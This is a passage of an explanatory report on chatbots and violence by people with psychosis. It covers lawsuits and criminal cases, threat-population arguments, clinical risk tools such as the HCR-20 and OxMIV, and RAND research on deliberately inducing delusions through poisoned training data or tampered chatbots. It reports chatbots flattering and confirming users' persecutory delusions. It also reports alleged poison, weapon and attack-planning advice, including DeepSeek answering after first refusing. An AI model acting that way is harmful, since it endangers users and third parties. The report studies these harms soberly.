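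The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs* reported that police arrested a woman in 2025 and accused her of using the chatbot for that purpose. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder and food contamination, but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. 99.7 The Fox's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reports, says prosecutors could not prove an "overt act" and lacked medical records and preserved physical evidence. She faces no charges, and no court has found that she tried to harm anyone.

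Nobody has reported a psychiatric diagnosis either. The complaint refers to her "mistrust and delusions", meaning her fears that Gates was spying on her and intended to walk out and leave her and the children penniless. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* adds that the supposed delusions included a belief that he was abusive. Gates has an interest in calling his wife's accusations delusions. People going through a divorce often fear that a spouse is watching them or hiding money. Sometimes they are right, and even a mistaken fear is not necessarily a delusion.

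The allegation of practical help is much more detailed. Gates claims that ChatGPT gave his wife instructions and advice on concealment over several months. She allegedly presented some of her questions as self-protection, telling the chatbot that her husband might poison her. It reportedly replied to one of them, "you're asking it for exactly the right reason." If the screenshots are accurate and complete, sycophancy led the chatbot to accept her explanation, and it then gave her information about poison as well as supporting her fears.

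OpenAI responded that it had banned the user and given information to the police. The lawsuit is pending. If a court upholds the plaintiffs' account, this will be the clearest example of a chatbot both strengthening a motive and providing practical help, but the user may not have been psychotic.

### The Florida State University shooting

The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and wounded six others, is a useful comparison because the main allegation is about planning. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on where and when to attack and what weapon to use. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into the chatbot's role.

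The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead, sued the following month. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, is before a federal court in Tallahassee and names Ikner and the OpenAI companies as defendants. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports her allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI denies this and has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. The widow replied that constitutional free speech protections do not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

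OpenAI also told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online. If so, the uplift was small, but a chatbot can still save time by bringing scattered facts together and answering follow-up questions, which may help someone who would not have managed the research alone. According to press accounts of the chat logs, the user asked about the weapon shortly before the shooting began, when a quick answer would have been most useful.

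These allegations do not describe Ikner as delusional, and he cannot be diagnosed from the published claims about his chats. He cannot be diagnosed from the crime either, because Peterson, Densley and colleagues found that psychosis played no part in most of the American mass shootings they examined.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Psychotic, and according to whom? | Chatbot's part in the motive | Chatbot's part in means or planning | What a court has established |
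|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chail | Yes, according to the judge and two of three psychiatrists | Strengthened an existing plan; also helped him abandon it | Almost none | Guilt, mental state and the content of the chats |
| Soelberg | Probably, judging by his chats; history of mental health struggles | Reinforced fears about his mother | None in the public chats; some transcripts missing | Nothing about the chatbot's role, which is alleged |
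| Gavalas | Delusions alleged by his father | Allegedly convinced him he had to free an AI wife | Allegedly proposed the mission and its target | Nothing; allegations in a lawsuit |
| Taylor | Diagnosed with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder | He believed that OpenAI had killed Juliet | None reported | Nothing about the chatbot's role |
| Hourican | Not established | Fear of imagined attackers | None reported | Nothing |
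| North Carolina | "Delusions" alleged by her husband; no reported diagnosis | Allegedly fed mistrust of her husband | Allegedly detailed | Nothing; prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Florida State University | Not alleged in the published claims | Encouragement alleged by the widow; OpenAI denies it | Alleged advice on place, time and weapon | Nothing about the chatbot's liability |

### Motive or technical help

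The evidence of psychosis is strongest for Chail, Taylor and Soelberg, and the chatbot mainly affected what they believed or how determined they were. None of them is known to have needed expert knowledge. A chatbot that refused every request for dangerous information would have made little difference to Chail, who bought his crossbow before he used Replika, or to Taylor, who had a knife. The most detailed claims that a chatbot gave practical help come from the North Carolina and Florida cases, where nobody has established that the user was psychotic.

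A chatbot can affect a motive in several ways. Replika may have made Chail more confident and more ready to act early, though it did not give him his grievance or his target. ChatGPT allegedly added to Soelberg's suspicions of someone he lived with and could easily reach. Gemini allegedly gave Gavalas a target unrelated to any quarrel of his own. The degrees of responsibility are very different, even though all three cases could be counted as "encouragement".

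Chail, Soelberg, Gavalas and Taylor were also all emotionally attached to their chatbots. Chail considered Sarai his girlfriend, Soelberg and ChatGPT exchanged declarations of love, Gavalas allegedly had an AI wife, and Taylor mourned Juliet. Most delusional users with such attachments do not hurt anyone, but these four also had someone to blame or fear (the Queen, his mother, federal agents and OpenAI, respectively). This pattern fits the earlier research on persecutory beliefs and anger, and suggests that an attachment to a chatbot is more worrying when the user thinks someone is threatening it or standing in the way.

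All four men also wanted or expected to die. Chail told the chatbot that he wanted to die, and assumed that guards would shoot him. Soelberg and Gavalas killed themselves. Someone checking such conversations for signs of danger to others therefore has reason to take suicidal statements seriously too, though most suicidal people are no threat to anyone else.

The link between delusion and motive partly reflects which cases people collect. Anyone who looks for violent users with delusions will mostly find delusional motives. A search for killers who asked a chatbot about weapons would turn up more cases like that of Tristan Roberts, an 18-year-old in Wales who murdered his mother in October 2025. DeepSeek's chatbot at first refused to answer his questions about weapons but later did. The weapon was an ordinary household tool, so the chatbot's practical help probably added little in this case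 too.

Detectives search a chat history for evidence that a suspect planned the crime, so they pick out questions about weapons, places and concealment. A lawyer suing the developer has to show that the product was defective, so they look for flattering replies that confirm a delusion. Soelberg chose which of his own chats to post, so part of the contrast between him and Ikner may come from who selected the messages.

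Even so, where psychosis is reasonably clear, the chatbots probably contributed mainly by strengthening a motive. The dates in Chail's case support this directly, and the weapons he and Taylor carried required no special knowledge. The missing Soelberg transcripts could change this conclusion, as could a finding that Gemini devised the Miami mission.

### How cases become public

A violent act is usually recorded in this literature only if someone finds the chats and has a reason to publish them. Prosecutors presented Chail's conversations in court. Soelberg had posted videos of his conversations on social media, and the press reported on them months before anyone sued. Gavalas's conversations became public through his father's lawsuit. If a man with the same delusions punches a neighbour and pleads guilty, the police may never look at his chatbot account, and his family has little to sue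 over. Deaths and spectacular plots are therefore much easier to find than the assaults that make up most violence by people with psychosis.

Lawsuits also depend on a company worth suing and a lawyer willing to take the case. Jay Edelson, who represents Adams's estate, told The Independent that hers was the first case to hold OpenAI accountable for risks to the public as well as to users, and that it "won't be the last". A single organisation can bring several cases at once. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Such announcements can suggest a sudden increase in harm even when the events happened months or years apart.

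In a complaint, plaintiffs argue their side and choose the worst messages from what may be thousands. The companies hold the complete records but have reasons not to release them, including users' privacy and their own legal defence. According to Daily Pioneer, the companies have argued in pending cases that chatbot output is protected speech, and have denied being directly responsible for crimes that users commit. If the courts accept the speech argument, some of these cases could end without a judge or jury deciding whether the chatbot influenced the user.

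News coverage groups together cases that have little in common clinically. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* places a woman's lawsuit about her stalker in a "cluster" with the Florida shooting and the Soelberg case. The grouping makes legal sense, since all three raise the question of whether OpenAI is liable for violence against other people, but it is of little use to psychiatrists because the users' mental states may have been quite different. The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, often appears in the same lists, though the dispute there is mainly about whether OpenAI should have alerted the police.

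Some of the counts are wrong. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* calls the North Carolina case the tenth homicide that ChatGPT "has been accused of abetting", but the alleged victim, James Gates, is alive, and prosecutors have dropped the charge of attempted murder.

Criminal proceedings can provide expert evidence of a delusion, which the civil complaints mostly lack. In Readfield, Maine, a man killed his wife and badly injured his mother in February 2025. A state forensic psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed that his wife had become part machine. The hours of use do not show what ChatGPT contributed, however, since an existing illness may have led him to use it so much.

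ChatGPT's prominence in the known cases is also poor evidence that it is more dangerous than its competitors. It has so many users that it would appear in most cases even if every chatbot carried the same risk. A fair comparison would require the number of delusional people using each product, which only the developers could begin to estimate.

Cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of violence are the least likely to become public, because there is no attack to sue over and the person has good reason to keep quiet. Chail's case shows that this is possible, but the public knows about it only because he had already climbed into the castle grounds with a loaded crossbow.

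## Are people with severe mental illness a threat population for AI-assisted harm?

A threat population is a group whose members are likely enough to attempt serious harm that developers should plan safeguards around them. People with severe mental illness are not a threat population, because hardly any of them attempt serious harm. But a few people in psychotic episodes are dangerous, and AI could make them more dangerous. Developers can prepare for those few without treating a diagnosis as a warning sign.

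### The case for planning around them

The argument for calling them a threat population has four steps:

1. Some people in psychotic episodes want to do serious harm.
2. Lack of skill or planning now stops most of them.
3. AI can supply what they lack.
4. Developers should therefore plan safeguards around them.

"Severe mental illness" is too broad a label for this argument, which depends on delusions and disorganised thinking that many people in the category do not have.

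Some people want to do serious harm during psychotic episodes. Chail was psychotic when he went to Windsor Castle to kill the Queen, although he had first decided to do it while he was well. But almost any large group contains a few people who want to hurt others, so people with severe mental illness are a distinct threat population only if the proportion is unusually high. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a Dutch study of 140 people who became foreign fighters or tried to travel abroad for terrorism. About 2% had schizophrenia, roughly twice the rate in the general population, but that is only three people. The excess is larger among terrorists who act alone.

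The wish to do harm may not last either, since delusions change and anger fades. A catastrophe needs only one person with a lasting grievance, but that is a reason to worry about very few people.

### What stops people now

Nobody knows how many people in psychotic episodes give up on an attack because they lack the skill or can't keep to a plan, since people who give up rarely leave a record. The known attackers, Chail and Taylor, are little help in estimating the number because they carried weapons that needed no expertise. Carefully planned attacks on strangers are unusual even among psychotic people who kill strangers. That could be because few want to carry out such attacks, or because many want to but can't.

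*An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) found that lone actors and small independent cells that had pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons largely matched their ambitions to their abilities. If most would-be attackers do this, there may be no large group of frustrated attackers waiting for help from AI. But they may also aim higher once AI makes them more capable.

Someone too disorganised to plan an attack will also struggle to hold a grudge against one target for months. Someone with delusional disorder may hold a grudge for years, but can often plan well enough without a chatbot. The concern that chatbots could supply missing planning ability therefore applies mainly to people who have a lasting wish to do harm but can't organise it. Nobody has counted these people, but they surely exist, because some people with schizophrenia have systematic delusions as well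 as poor memory and concentration.

There is better evidence that attackers with mental illness lack helpers. In CNA's *Domestic Terrorism Offender Level Database Life Histories* (2025), American domestic terrorists with a history of mental health problems tended to have weaker ties to extremist groups. A group can provide money, skills and people who spot mistakes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites research that links larger and better connected terrorist organisations to deadlier attacks. An AI system might give a lone attacker some of the help that a group would provide.

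### What AI can supply

AI provides knowledge more readily than persistence. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices using several leading language models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only ordinary internet search. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider evidence on uplift as mixed. Earlier trials found little or no effect, while a more recent one found that AI gave substantial help with harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. The earlier trials were small and tested outdated models, so the later results are a better guide.

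These results may not carry over to someone in a psychotic episode. To use a chatbot well, a person has to ask for the right thing, notice when the answer is wrong and stay with the task for days or weeks. Someone whose beliefs about who is persecuting them change every hour would make little progress, even with expert advice.

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, weaken this objection. An agent can keep track of a goal, divide it into steps and continue working when the user loses track of the plan. For now, it can do this much better on a computer than in the physical world. If a man believes that his neighbour is poisoning him, an agent could send hundreds of accusations to the neighbour's employer, but it could not attack the neighbour in the street. Online harassment may therefore be more likely than a sophisticated physical attack. Such harassment can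 ruin the victim's life, but it is far from the mass-casualty harm that people usually have in mind when they discuss threat populations.

### Whether different safeguards are needed

Developers may not need to plan around people with psychosis as a group, even if AI can help some of them carry out attacks. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon should refuse everyone, whether they are deluded, vengeful or merely curious. A user's illness matters to the design only if it requires a different safeguard.

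A model trained to detect hostile language could miss someone like Hourican, who was preparing to defend himself. Refusing to give information does not help a user whose chatbot agrees that someone is out to get them. Developers have good reason to test their models on conversations like these. The tests would mainly benefit the users, who suffer most of the harm, and the company would not need to know who has a diagnosis.

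### A thought experiment about planning

Suppose that people with psychosis commit 3.9% of planned attacks. This was their share of violent adults in the imaginary city described earlier, and their real share of planned attacks could be quite different. Suppose also that poor planning stops 90% of would-be attackers with psychosis but only 50% of others, and that AI agents then remove this barrier for everyone.

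For every 100 attacks today, people with psychosis commit 3.9. Only one in ten would-be attackers with psychosis gets past the barrier to carrying out an attack, so those 3.9 attacks imply 39 would-be attackers. People without psychosis commit the other 96.1 attacks, and half of their would-be attackers get past the barrier, which implies about 192 would-be attackers. Without the barrier, all 231 would attack, and about 17% of them would be people with psychosis.

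| | With psychosis | Without psychosis | Share with psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks now | 3.9 | 96.1 | 3.9% |
| Would-be attackers stopped by poor planning | 35.1 | 96.1 | 26.8% |
| Attacks once AI removes the barrier | 39 | 192.2 | 16.9% |

The same result follows from the odds that an attacker has psychosis:

new odds = old odds × (proportion of others who get through now / proportion with psychosis who get through now)

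The old odds are 3.9 to 96.1, or about 0.041. Multiplying by 0.5/0.1 gives 0.203, a share of 16.9%. The increase depends on how much worse people with psychosis are at carrying out a plan. If poor planning stopped 60% of them instead of 90%, their share would rise to only 4.8%.

The example also assumes that AI removes the barrier completely for everyone, although people with psychosis might find an agent harder to direct. Suppose the barrier disappears for other people but still stops 80% of would-be attackers with psychosis. Each group then commits twice as many attacks, and the share committed by people with psychosis stays at 3.9%. If the barrier still stops 85% of would-be attackers with psychosis, their share falls to about 3%, even though they commit more attacks than they did without AI.

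Some people who fail to carry out a complicated attack may already be committing a simpler one. AI would make their violence worse without increasing the number of attackers. In the original version of the example, 96 of the 131 additional attacks come from people without psychosis, so a developer who planned only for people with psychosis would miss most of the increase.

### A dangerous class or a few dangerous people

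People who argue about this subject often conflate three claims: that people with psychosis are dangerous as a class, that a few of them are dangerous enough to matter, and that a diagnosis helps identify those few. The thought experiment shows how the second can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose the attacks take place in a country with 100 million adults, of whom one million have a psychotic disorder, and that there are 100 planned attacks a year before AI agents arrive. After the agents arrive, 39 of the million people with psychosis carry out an attack each year, or about one in 26,000. This is 20 times the rate among everyone else, but more than 99.99% of people with psychosis attack nobody that year, so it would be wrong to call them dangerous as a class.

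Thirty-five extra attacks a year could still kill many people, and the government and AI companies ought to try to prevent them. Searching by diagnosis would be a poor way to do this, because the authorities would have to investigate a million people to find 39 attackers and would miss the other 192.

In practice they might not even find the 39, because many ill attackers have no diagnosis. In the Dutch study of foreign fighters, 6% had a diagnosed disorder and another 20% showed signs of undiagnosed mental health problems. CNA had to combine several kinds of evidence about offenders' mental health, because poor access to treatment and the stigma of seeking help leave gaps in the records. There is also no typical lone attacker to look for. *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, a review of 109 sources by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, identified the variety among lone-actor terrorists as one of the main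 themes.

A specific combination of signs, such as a persecutory belief, anger and a named target, would be more informative than a diagnosis. It would also apply to people who are not ill.

### The record of mass-casualty attackers

NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, cites a database of more than 517 cases since 1990 in which violent groups or individuals outside government pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or tried to use them. Very few of them caused mass casualties, whether or not they were mentally ill.

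An organisation carried out one of the worst attacks. In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring more than 1,000, according to NDU Press. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end. His lawyers later argued that he was mentally unfit for trial, but the Japanese courts disagreed, and the government executed him in 2018. His followers shared his apocalyptic beliefs, but a belief that someone learns from their religious community does not normally count as a delusion.

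Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists, so it does not resemble a lone psychotic person whose disorganisation hinders planning. But it offers some support for the argument about AI. If its leader, Shoko Asahara, was psychotic, as his defenders suggested, then his followers did the planning and technical work for a psychotic person. A capable and obedient AI agent could in principle do the same for a deluded person with no followers.

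The second case is the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*. The US Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. A federal judge then authorised a panel of behavioural experts to study his psychiatric records for lessons about preventing bioterrorism.

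The panel found the case against Ivins persuasive. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) reports that it called him "psychologically disposed to undertake the mailings" and said his history of mental problems should have disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens. The panel described his motives as revenge and a desire for personal and professional validation, according to The Washington Times (2011). Neither motive requires psychosis. Ivins had complained in emails of paranoid and delusional thoughts, but he recognised them as such, unlike a person with a fixed delusion.

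The panel's conclusions have weaknesses. No court ever tested the evidence against Ivins. A separate review by the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone was insufficient to prove that he was responsible (KUNC, 2011). The review did not consider psychological or behavioural evidence, so it neither supports nor undermines the panel's reading of his records. The panel treated his psychiatric history as further circumstantial evidence of guilt, but many people with a similar history never attack anyone. An article in The Hospitalist argued that experts who offer a psychological opinion while also assisting the police risk bias, and noted that most of the panel's behavioural analysts were not board-certified forensic psychiatrists.

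According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists. This is compatible with the view that Ivins should not have worked with anthrax. A laboratory can examine the behaviour of the few staff who have access to deadly material, and mistakenly excluding one of them does limited damage. An AI company that applied the same approach to hundreds of millions of chatbot users would wrongly suspect a vast number of people.

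Aum and Ivins, if he was guilty, already had the skills that a chatbot might have provided. But they succeeded when such an attack required expertise, so successful attackers would tend to be people who had it. These cases can't show who would try if AI made expertise unnecessary.

### Where threat models leave out illness

AI developers usually describe potential attackers by what they can do. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of 12 developers for a master's project at Tsinghua University. Anthropic's policy refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Magic's policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia give no specific description of an attacker. In the passages Zhang quotes, words such as "terrorists" and "malicious" come closest to describing a motive,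 and no passage mentions mental illness.

Zhang proposes a more systematic description based on six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels. The levels for time range from less than 24 hours to more than six months.

A developer could use this scheme for psychotic attackers without referring to a diagnosis. Someone in a manic episode who acts on impulse would be at the bottom of the scale for time, while an engineer with delusional disorder might be at the top for time and high for technical skill. Two people with schizophrenia could differ just as much. However, the scheme has no attribute for whether a person can concentrate and keep to a plan, and an AI agent might help with both. A developer who tested only whether a model gives novices expert knowledge would not find out whether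 it also helps a disorganised person stay organised.

Developers can reasonably leave motive out of a threat model when deciding whether an AI model's knowledge makes it unsafe to release, because that knowledge is dangerous if someone wants to misuse it, whatever their reason. But such a threat model can't account for the risk that a chatbot gives someone a motive.

Bengio and colleagues discuss psychosis and weapons in separate parts of their report. In the chapter on biological and chemical risks, the possible attackers are novices and malicious people with expertise. They discuss psychosis under risks to human autonomy, where they describe users with mental health problems as people whom chatbots might harm. They note that these users may rely on AI more heavily and may be more likely to have their symptoms amplified by it, but they found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular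 mental health problem.

It is reasonable to cover deluded users and people seeking weapons in separate chapters, since most deluded users are at risk themselves and most people seeking weapons are not known to be deluded. But neither chapter covers a user who is both ill and dangerous. Protecting that user from a chatbot that confirms their delusions may also protect other people.

### Inducing delusions on purpose

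In *Manipulating Minds* (Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, 2025), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied a different danger. They asked whether a hostile state could threaten national security by using AI to make people delusional. They found 49 documented cases of what they call AI-induced psychosis, and about half of the people had previous mental health conditions, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. RAND's own summary puts the proportion higher, at "most", but it also counts people who already had delusions.

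Treyger and colleagues distinguish delusions that chatbots reinforce by accident, delusions that an adversary induces deliberately, and delusions caused by a future AI system with harmful aims of its own. They consider accidental reinforcement the most plausible, but expect it to be limited in scale and not concentrated among people who could affect national security. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* also mentions both limits.

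Deliberate attacks could in theory work in several ways. Kiplinger describes an adversary who fills the internet with fake websites, hoping developers will train their models on them, or who hacks a target's device and installs a tampered chatbot. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis* describes a more elaborate scenario, in which the adversary isolates an intelligence officer from other people, fills their social media with conspiracy theories and encourages them to use AI more and more.

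Such an attack would be difficult. Most people are probably not susceptible, and a leading AI company would probably notice a large campaign. Beliefs also don't reliably lead to particular actions. An officer who became convinced that a chatbot was sentient might leak secrets, but might equally stop going to work or tell a colleague. Targeting someone by poisoning a model's training data would be even harder. HSToday reports RAND's conclusion that control of just 0.1% of the data could make a model produce falsehoods or gibberish, but making one chosen person psychotic would be much more difficult.

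Kiplinger, a business newsletter, predicts that countries such as China and Russia "will weaponize" AI to cause psychosis, but this goes further than the evidence. Treyger and colleagues argue that America's adversaries are interested in psychological effects, which is much more plausible than the idea that they can produce psychosis on demand. None of the documented cases in the available summaries of the study involves a foreign attack.

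If such attacks became possible, officials, soldiers and those close to them would be most at risk. Treyger and colleagues recommend training in how to resist manipulation for people in high-value and high-risk groups who have no known history of psychosis. A safeguard designed around patients with severe mental illness would miss many of the people an adversary most wanted to reach.

### When a chatbot creates the intent

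The argument for a threat population assumes that dangerous people already exist and that AI merely makes them more capable. But a chatbot that strengthens a persecutory belief might also increase the number of people who want to do harm. Gavalas's father alleges that Gemini did this to his son. The number of attacks depends on both factors:

attacks = number of people who want to attack × proportion who are able to

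When a model refuses dangerous requests, it can reduce only the proportion of would-be attackers who are able to carry out an attack. Nearly everyone is already able to attack someone with a kitchen knife, so refusals do almost nothing to prevent such attacks. A model that stops confirming persecutory beliefs might reduce the number of people who want to attack. If a chatbot increased that number by 20% and doubled the proportion of them who were able to, there would be 2.4 times as many attacks, but a developer who looked only at ability would expect them only to double.

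Intent can also weaken, as it did when Chail gave himself up, so an accurate estimate of AI's effect on violence would have to subtract the attacks that chatbots prevent.

People also move in and out of psychosis, so a company could not rely on a list drawn up once. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) traces many cases back to ordinary use, and at that stage the future patient looks much like millions of other users. If the company waited for a diagnosis before marking an account as high-risk, the person may already be in treatment and less dangerous than before.

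### The cost of the label

Calling people with severe mental illness a threat population would do harm even if no company acted on it. Stories about violence by mentally ill people already make the public think worse of mentally ill people in general, and "AI psychosis" gives reporters another reason to write such stories. The label could affect employment, housing and how the police respond to someone in distress. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which general-purpose AI systems expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions. A developer who trained a model to treat these users as potential attackers could make that stigma worse.

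Companies might also respond by restricting what these users can do, which would take away real benefits. Bengio and colleagues report that specialist chatbots can produce small to moderate improvements in depression. People who talk to a chatbot at night because nobody else is awake would also lose those conversations.

Labelling people with severe mental illness a threat population could lead to more violence if it discouraged them from getting treatment. Nielssen and Large's figure is one homicide before treatment for every 629 people who develop psychosis, or about 159 per 100,000. If fear of the label made people wait 5% longer for treatment, and the risk was spread evenly over the untreated period, there would be about eight more killings per 100,000. Nobody has measured such a delay, but even a small one could cancel out the benefit of a safeguard that prevented only a few sophisticated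 attacks.

Avoiding the subject to prevent stigma would be a mistake. Families of people who died have an interest in knowing whether a chatbot encouraged the violence, and developers can't fix a fault that nobody will describe. Developers can describe the dangerous situation, such as a chatbot agreeing that a user's mother is poisoning him, without treating everyone with his diagnosis as dangerous.

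Treating a diagnosis as a sign of danger would probably also lead people to hide it. Ivins did not disclose his mental illness on medical forms, according to The Washington Times, and he had a career to lose. Chatbot users would have a similar reason to hide an illness if they expected that admitting it would bring restrictions or a visit from the police, and the chatbot would then have less chance of directing them to a doctor.

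## How clinicians assess a patient whose delusions involve AI

A psychiatrist who thinks a patient might hurt someone has to work out what the patient could do, to whom, and what would prevent it. Forensic psychiatrists, who mostly treat people who have broken the law, usually rely on structured professional judgment, in which the clinician rates a fixed list of evidence-based factors and then reaches an overall judgment. The best-known list, the Historical Clinical Risk Management-20 (HCR-20), has no item about AI, but most of what matters about a patient's chatbot use fits under its existing headings.

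### How the HCR-20 works

The third and current version came out in 2013. *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders* lists its 20 items and the periods they cover.

| Scale | Period | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Historical (10) | The patient's past | Violence, other antisocial behaviour, relationships, employment, substance use, major mental disorder, personality disorder, traumatic experiences, violent attitudes, response to treatment or supervision |
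| Clinical (5) | Last six months | Insight, violent ideas or intent, symptoms of major mental disorder, instability, response to treatment or supervision |
| Risk management (5) | Next six months | Professional services and plans, living situation, personal support, response to treatment or supervision, stress and coping |

*The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* (Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues, 2021) describes a seven-step assessment. The clinician gathers information, rates whether each factor is present, and then rates how relevant it is to this patient's violence. For example, heavy drinking is highly relevant for a man who has only ever hit people when drunk, but much less so for an equally heavy drinker who was sober every time he hit someone.

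Some items on the rating sheet hosted by PsychDB, an online psychiatry reference, have several parts. Insight, for example, covers a patient's awareness of the illness, of the risk of violence and of the need for treatment. A patient who accepted that he was ill but refused his tablets because a chatbot warned him against them would have poor insight into his need for treatment, and probably a poor rating for his response to treatment.

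The fourth step is a formulation, which Gunenc, Fitton and Beazley (2024) describe in *Use of the HCR-20 Version 3 with Women* as a narrative that explains the person's difficulties in the light of their history and identifies what could be changed. The clinician uses it to write scenarios, which describe specific kinds of violence the patient might commit, and then a plan for preventing them. The last step is to rate the overall risk of violence, the risk of serious physical harm and the risk of imminent violence as low, moderate or high.

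The developers of the HCR-20 told clinicians using the second version not to add up the ratings, because any cut-off would be arbitrary. Someone with few risk factors who has bought a knife and named a victim is dangerous even if their total is low. Challinor and colleagues found that 176 of 191 studies of the second version used totals anyway. In the literature up to mid-2018, only one study tested whether using the HCR-20 changed the rate of violence, and none examined the scenarios or plans in the third version.

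The HCR-20 predicts violence with moderate accuracy. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) pooled nine studies of the second version in patients who had left secure hospitals. About 69% of the time, a randomly chosen patient who was later violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not, compared with 50% by chance. The ten historical items alone did about as well, at 72%. The other ten are still useful because they include most of the things that treatment can change. There were too few good studies of the third version to pool, and 49 of the 50 studies in the wider review had a high risk of bias.

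In *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment*, the forensic psychiatrist Silva (2020) argues that the HCR-20, a helpful memory aid, has become "a prophetic tool" in forensic services. Silva warns that it encourages narrative fallacies, in which a coherent story about a patient seems more predictive than it is. This mistake is easier to make when a patient's delusions involve AI, because the story is so striking.

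### What a formula can and can't add

A statistical tool calculates the risk with a formula instead of relying on the clinician's overall judgment. *Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such tool, the Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool (OxMIV), developed from the records of 58,771 Swedish patients with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorder. It uses 16 items to estimate the percentage chance of violent offending within a year. A previous conviction for violence multiplied the odds by about five, being male multiplied them by 2.3, and each extra ten years of age reduced them by more than a third.

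The researchers tested OxMIV on another 16,387 patients and flagged those with a predicted chance of offending above 5% as high risk. The tool flagged 62% of the patients who later offended (its sensitivity) and did not flag 94% of those who did not offend (its specificity). Only 11% of the flagged patients went on to offend (its positive predictive value).

About 220 of these patients committed a violent offence. OxMIV flagged about 136 of them, along with roughly a thousand patients who committed none. More than 99% of the patients below the cut-off did not offend, but calling every patient low-risk would have been right almost 99% of the time.

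In *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis*, Whiting, Mallett and colleagues (2023) tested OxMIV on the records of 1,145 people seen by two early psychosis services in England. They counted violent offences known to the police and any recorded violence that involved a weapon or an injury. OxMIV at first predicted less than a fifth of the actual violence, so they recalibrated it and used a 10% cut-off. They also checked whether clinicians, working without a structured tool, had noted a risk of violence at the time.

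| | OxMIV, Sweden | OxMIV, England | Clinicians, England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients violent within a year | About 1% | 11% | 11% |
| Sensitivity | 62% | 71% | 40% |
| Specificity | 94% | 66% | 89% |
| Positive predictive value | 11% | 22% | 31% |

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who were violent, was twice as high in England, even though OxMIV was worse there at telling violent patients from the rest. This was because violence was about eight times as common in the English sample.

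OxMIV found more of the violent patients than the clinicians did, partly because it flagged roughly 440 people and they flagged 167. But the clinicians also missed obvious warning signs, recording a risk for only about half of the 103 patients who had disclosed a previous violent offence. Whiting and colleagues suggest using OxMIV to decide who gets harmless extra help. Its positive predictive value was 22%, so it would be a poor basis for detaining anyone.

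OxMIV takes minutes to complete, while the HCR-20 takes hours and, according to *Validation and recalibration of OxMIV in predicting violent behaviour*, has rarely been validated in patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. But OxMIV has no item about delusions, so its estimate for a patient would be the same whether he feared his neighbour, an AI or nobody. A clinician still has to find out who might be in danger and why.

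### TRAP-18 and lone attackers

Police and threat assessors use a separate tool, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), for people who may be planning a terrorist attack alone. Like the HCR-20, it uses structured professional judgment. Guldimann and Meloy (2020), in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, divide its 18 items into ten long-standing characteristics and eight warning behaviours that tend to appear closer to an attack. Dr. Reid Meloy's *TRAP-18* page lists a personal grievance, an ideology and mental disorder among the long-standing characteristics. A diagnosis is therefore one item out of 18 and does not indicate that an attack is near.

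According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, four of the warning behaviours have distinguished attackers from non-attackers in several studies:

- pathway, which means researching, planning or preparing an attack
- identification, as when someone sees himself as a soldier for a cause or models himself on earlier attackers
- energy burst, a sudden increase in activity connected with the target
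- last resort, the conviction that violence is now necessary and cannot wait

Chail's purchase of a crossbow would count as pathway behaviour. A person who talks to a chatbot all night about one idea is more likely to be rated for fixation, which is one of the eight behaviours but not one of these four. TRAP-18 suits Chail better than it suits Soelberg, who had no political cause and was afraid of his mother.

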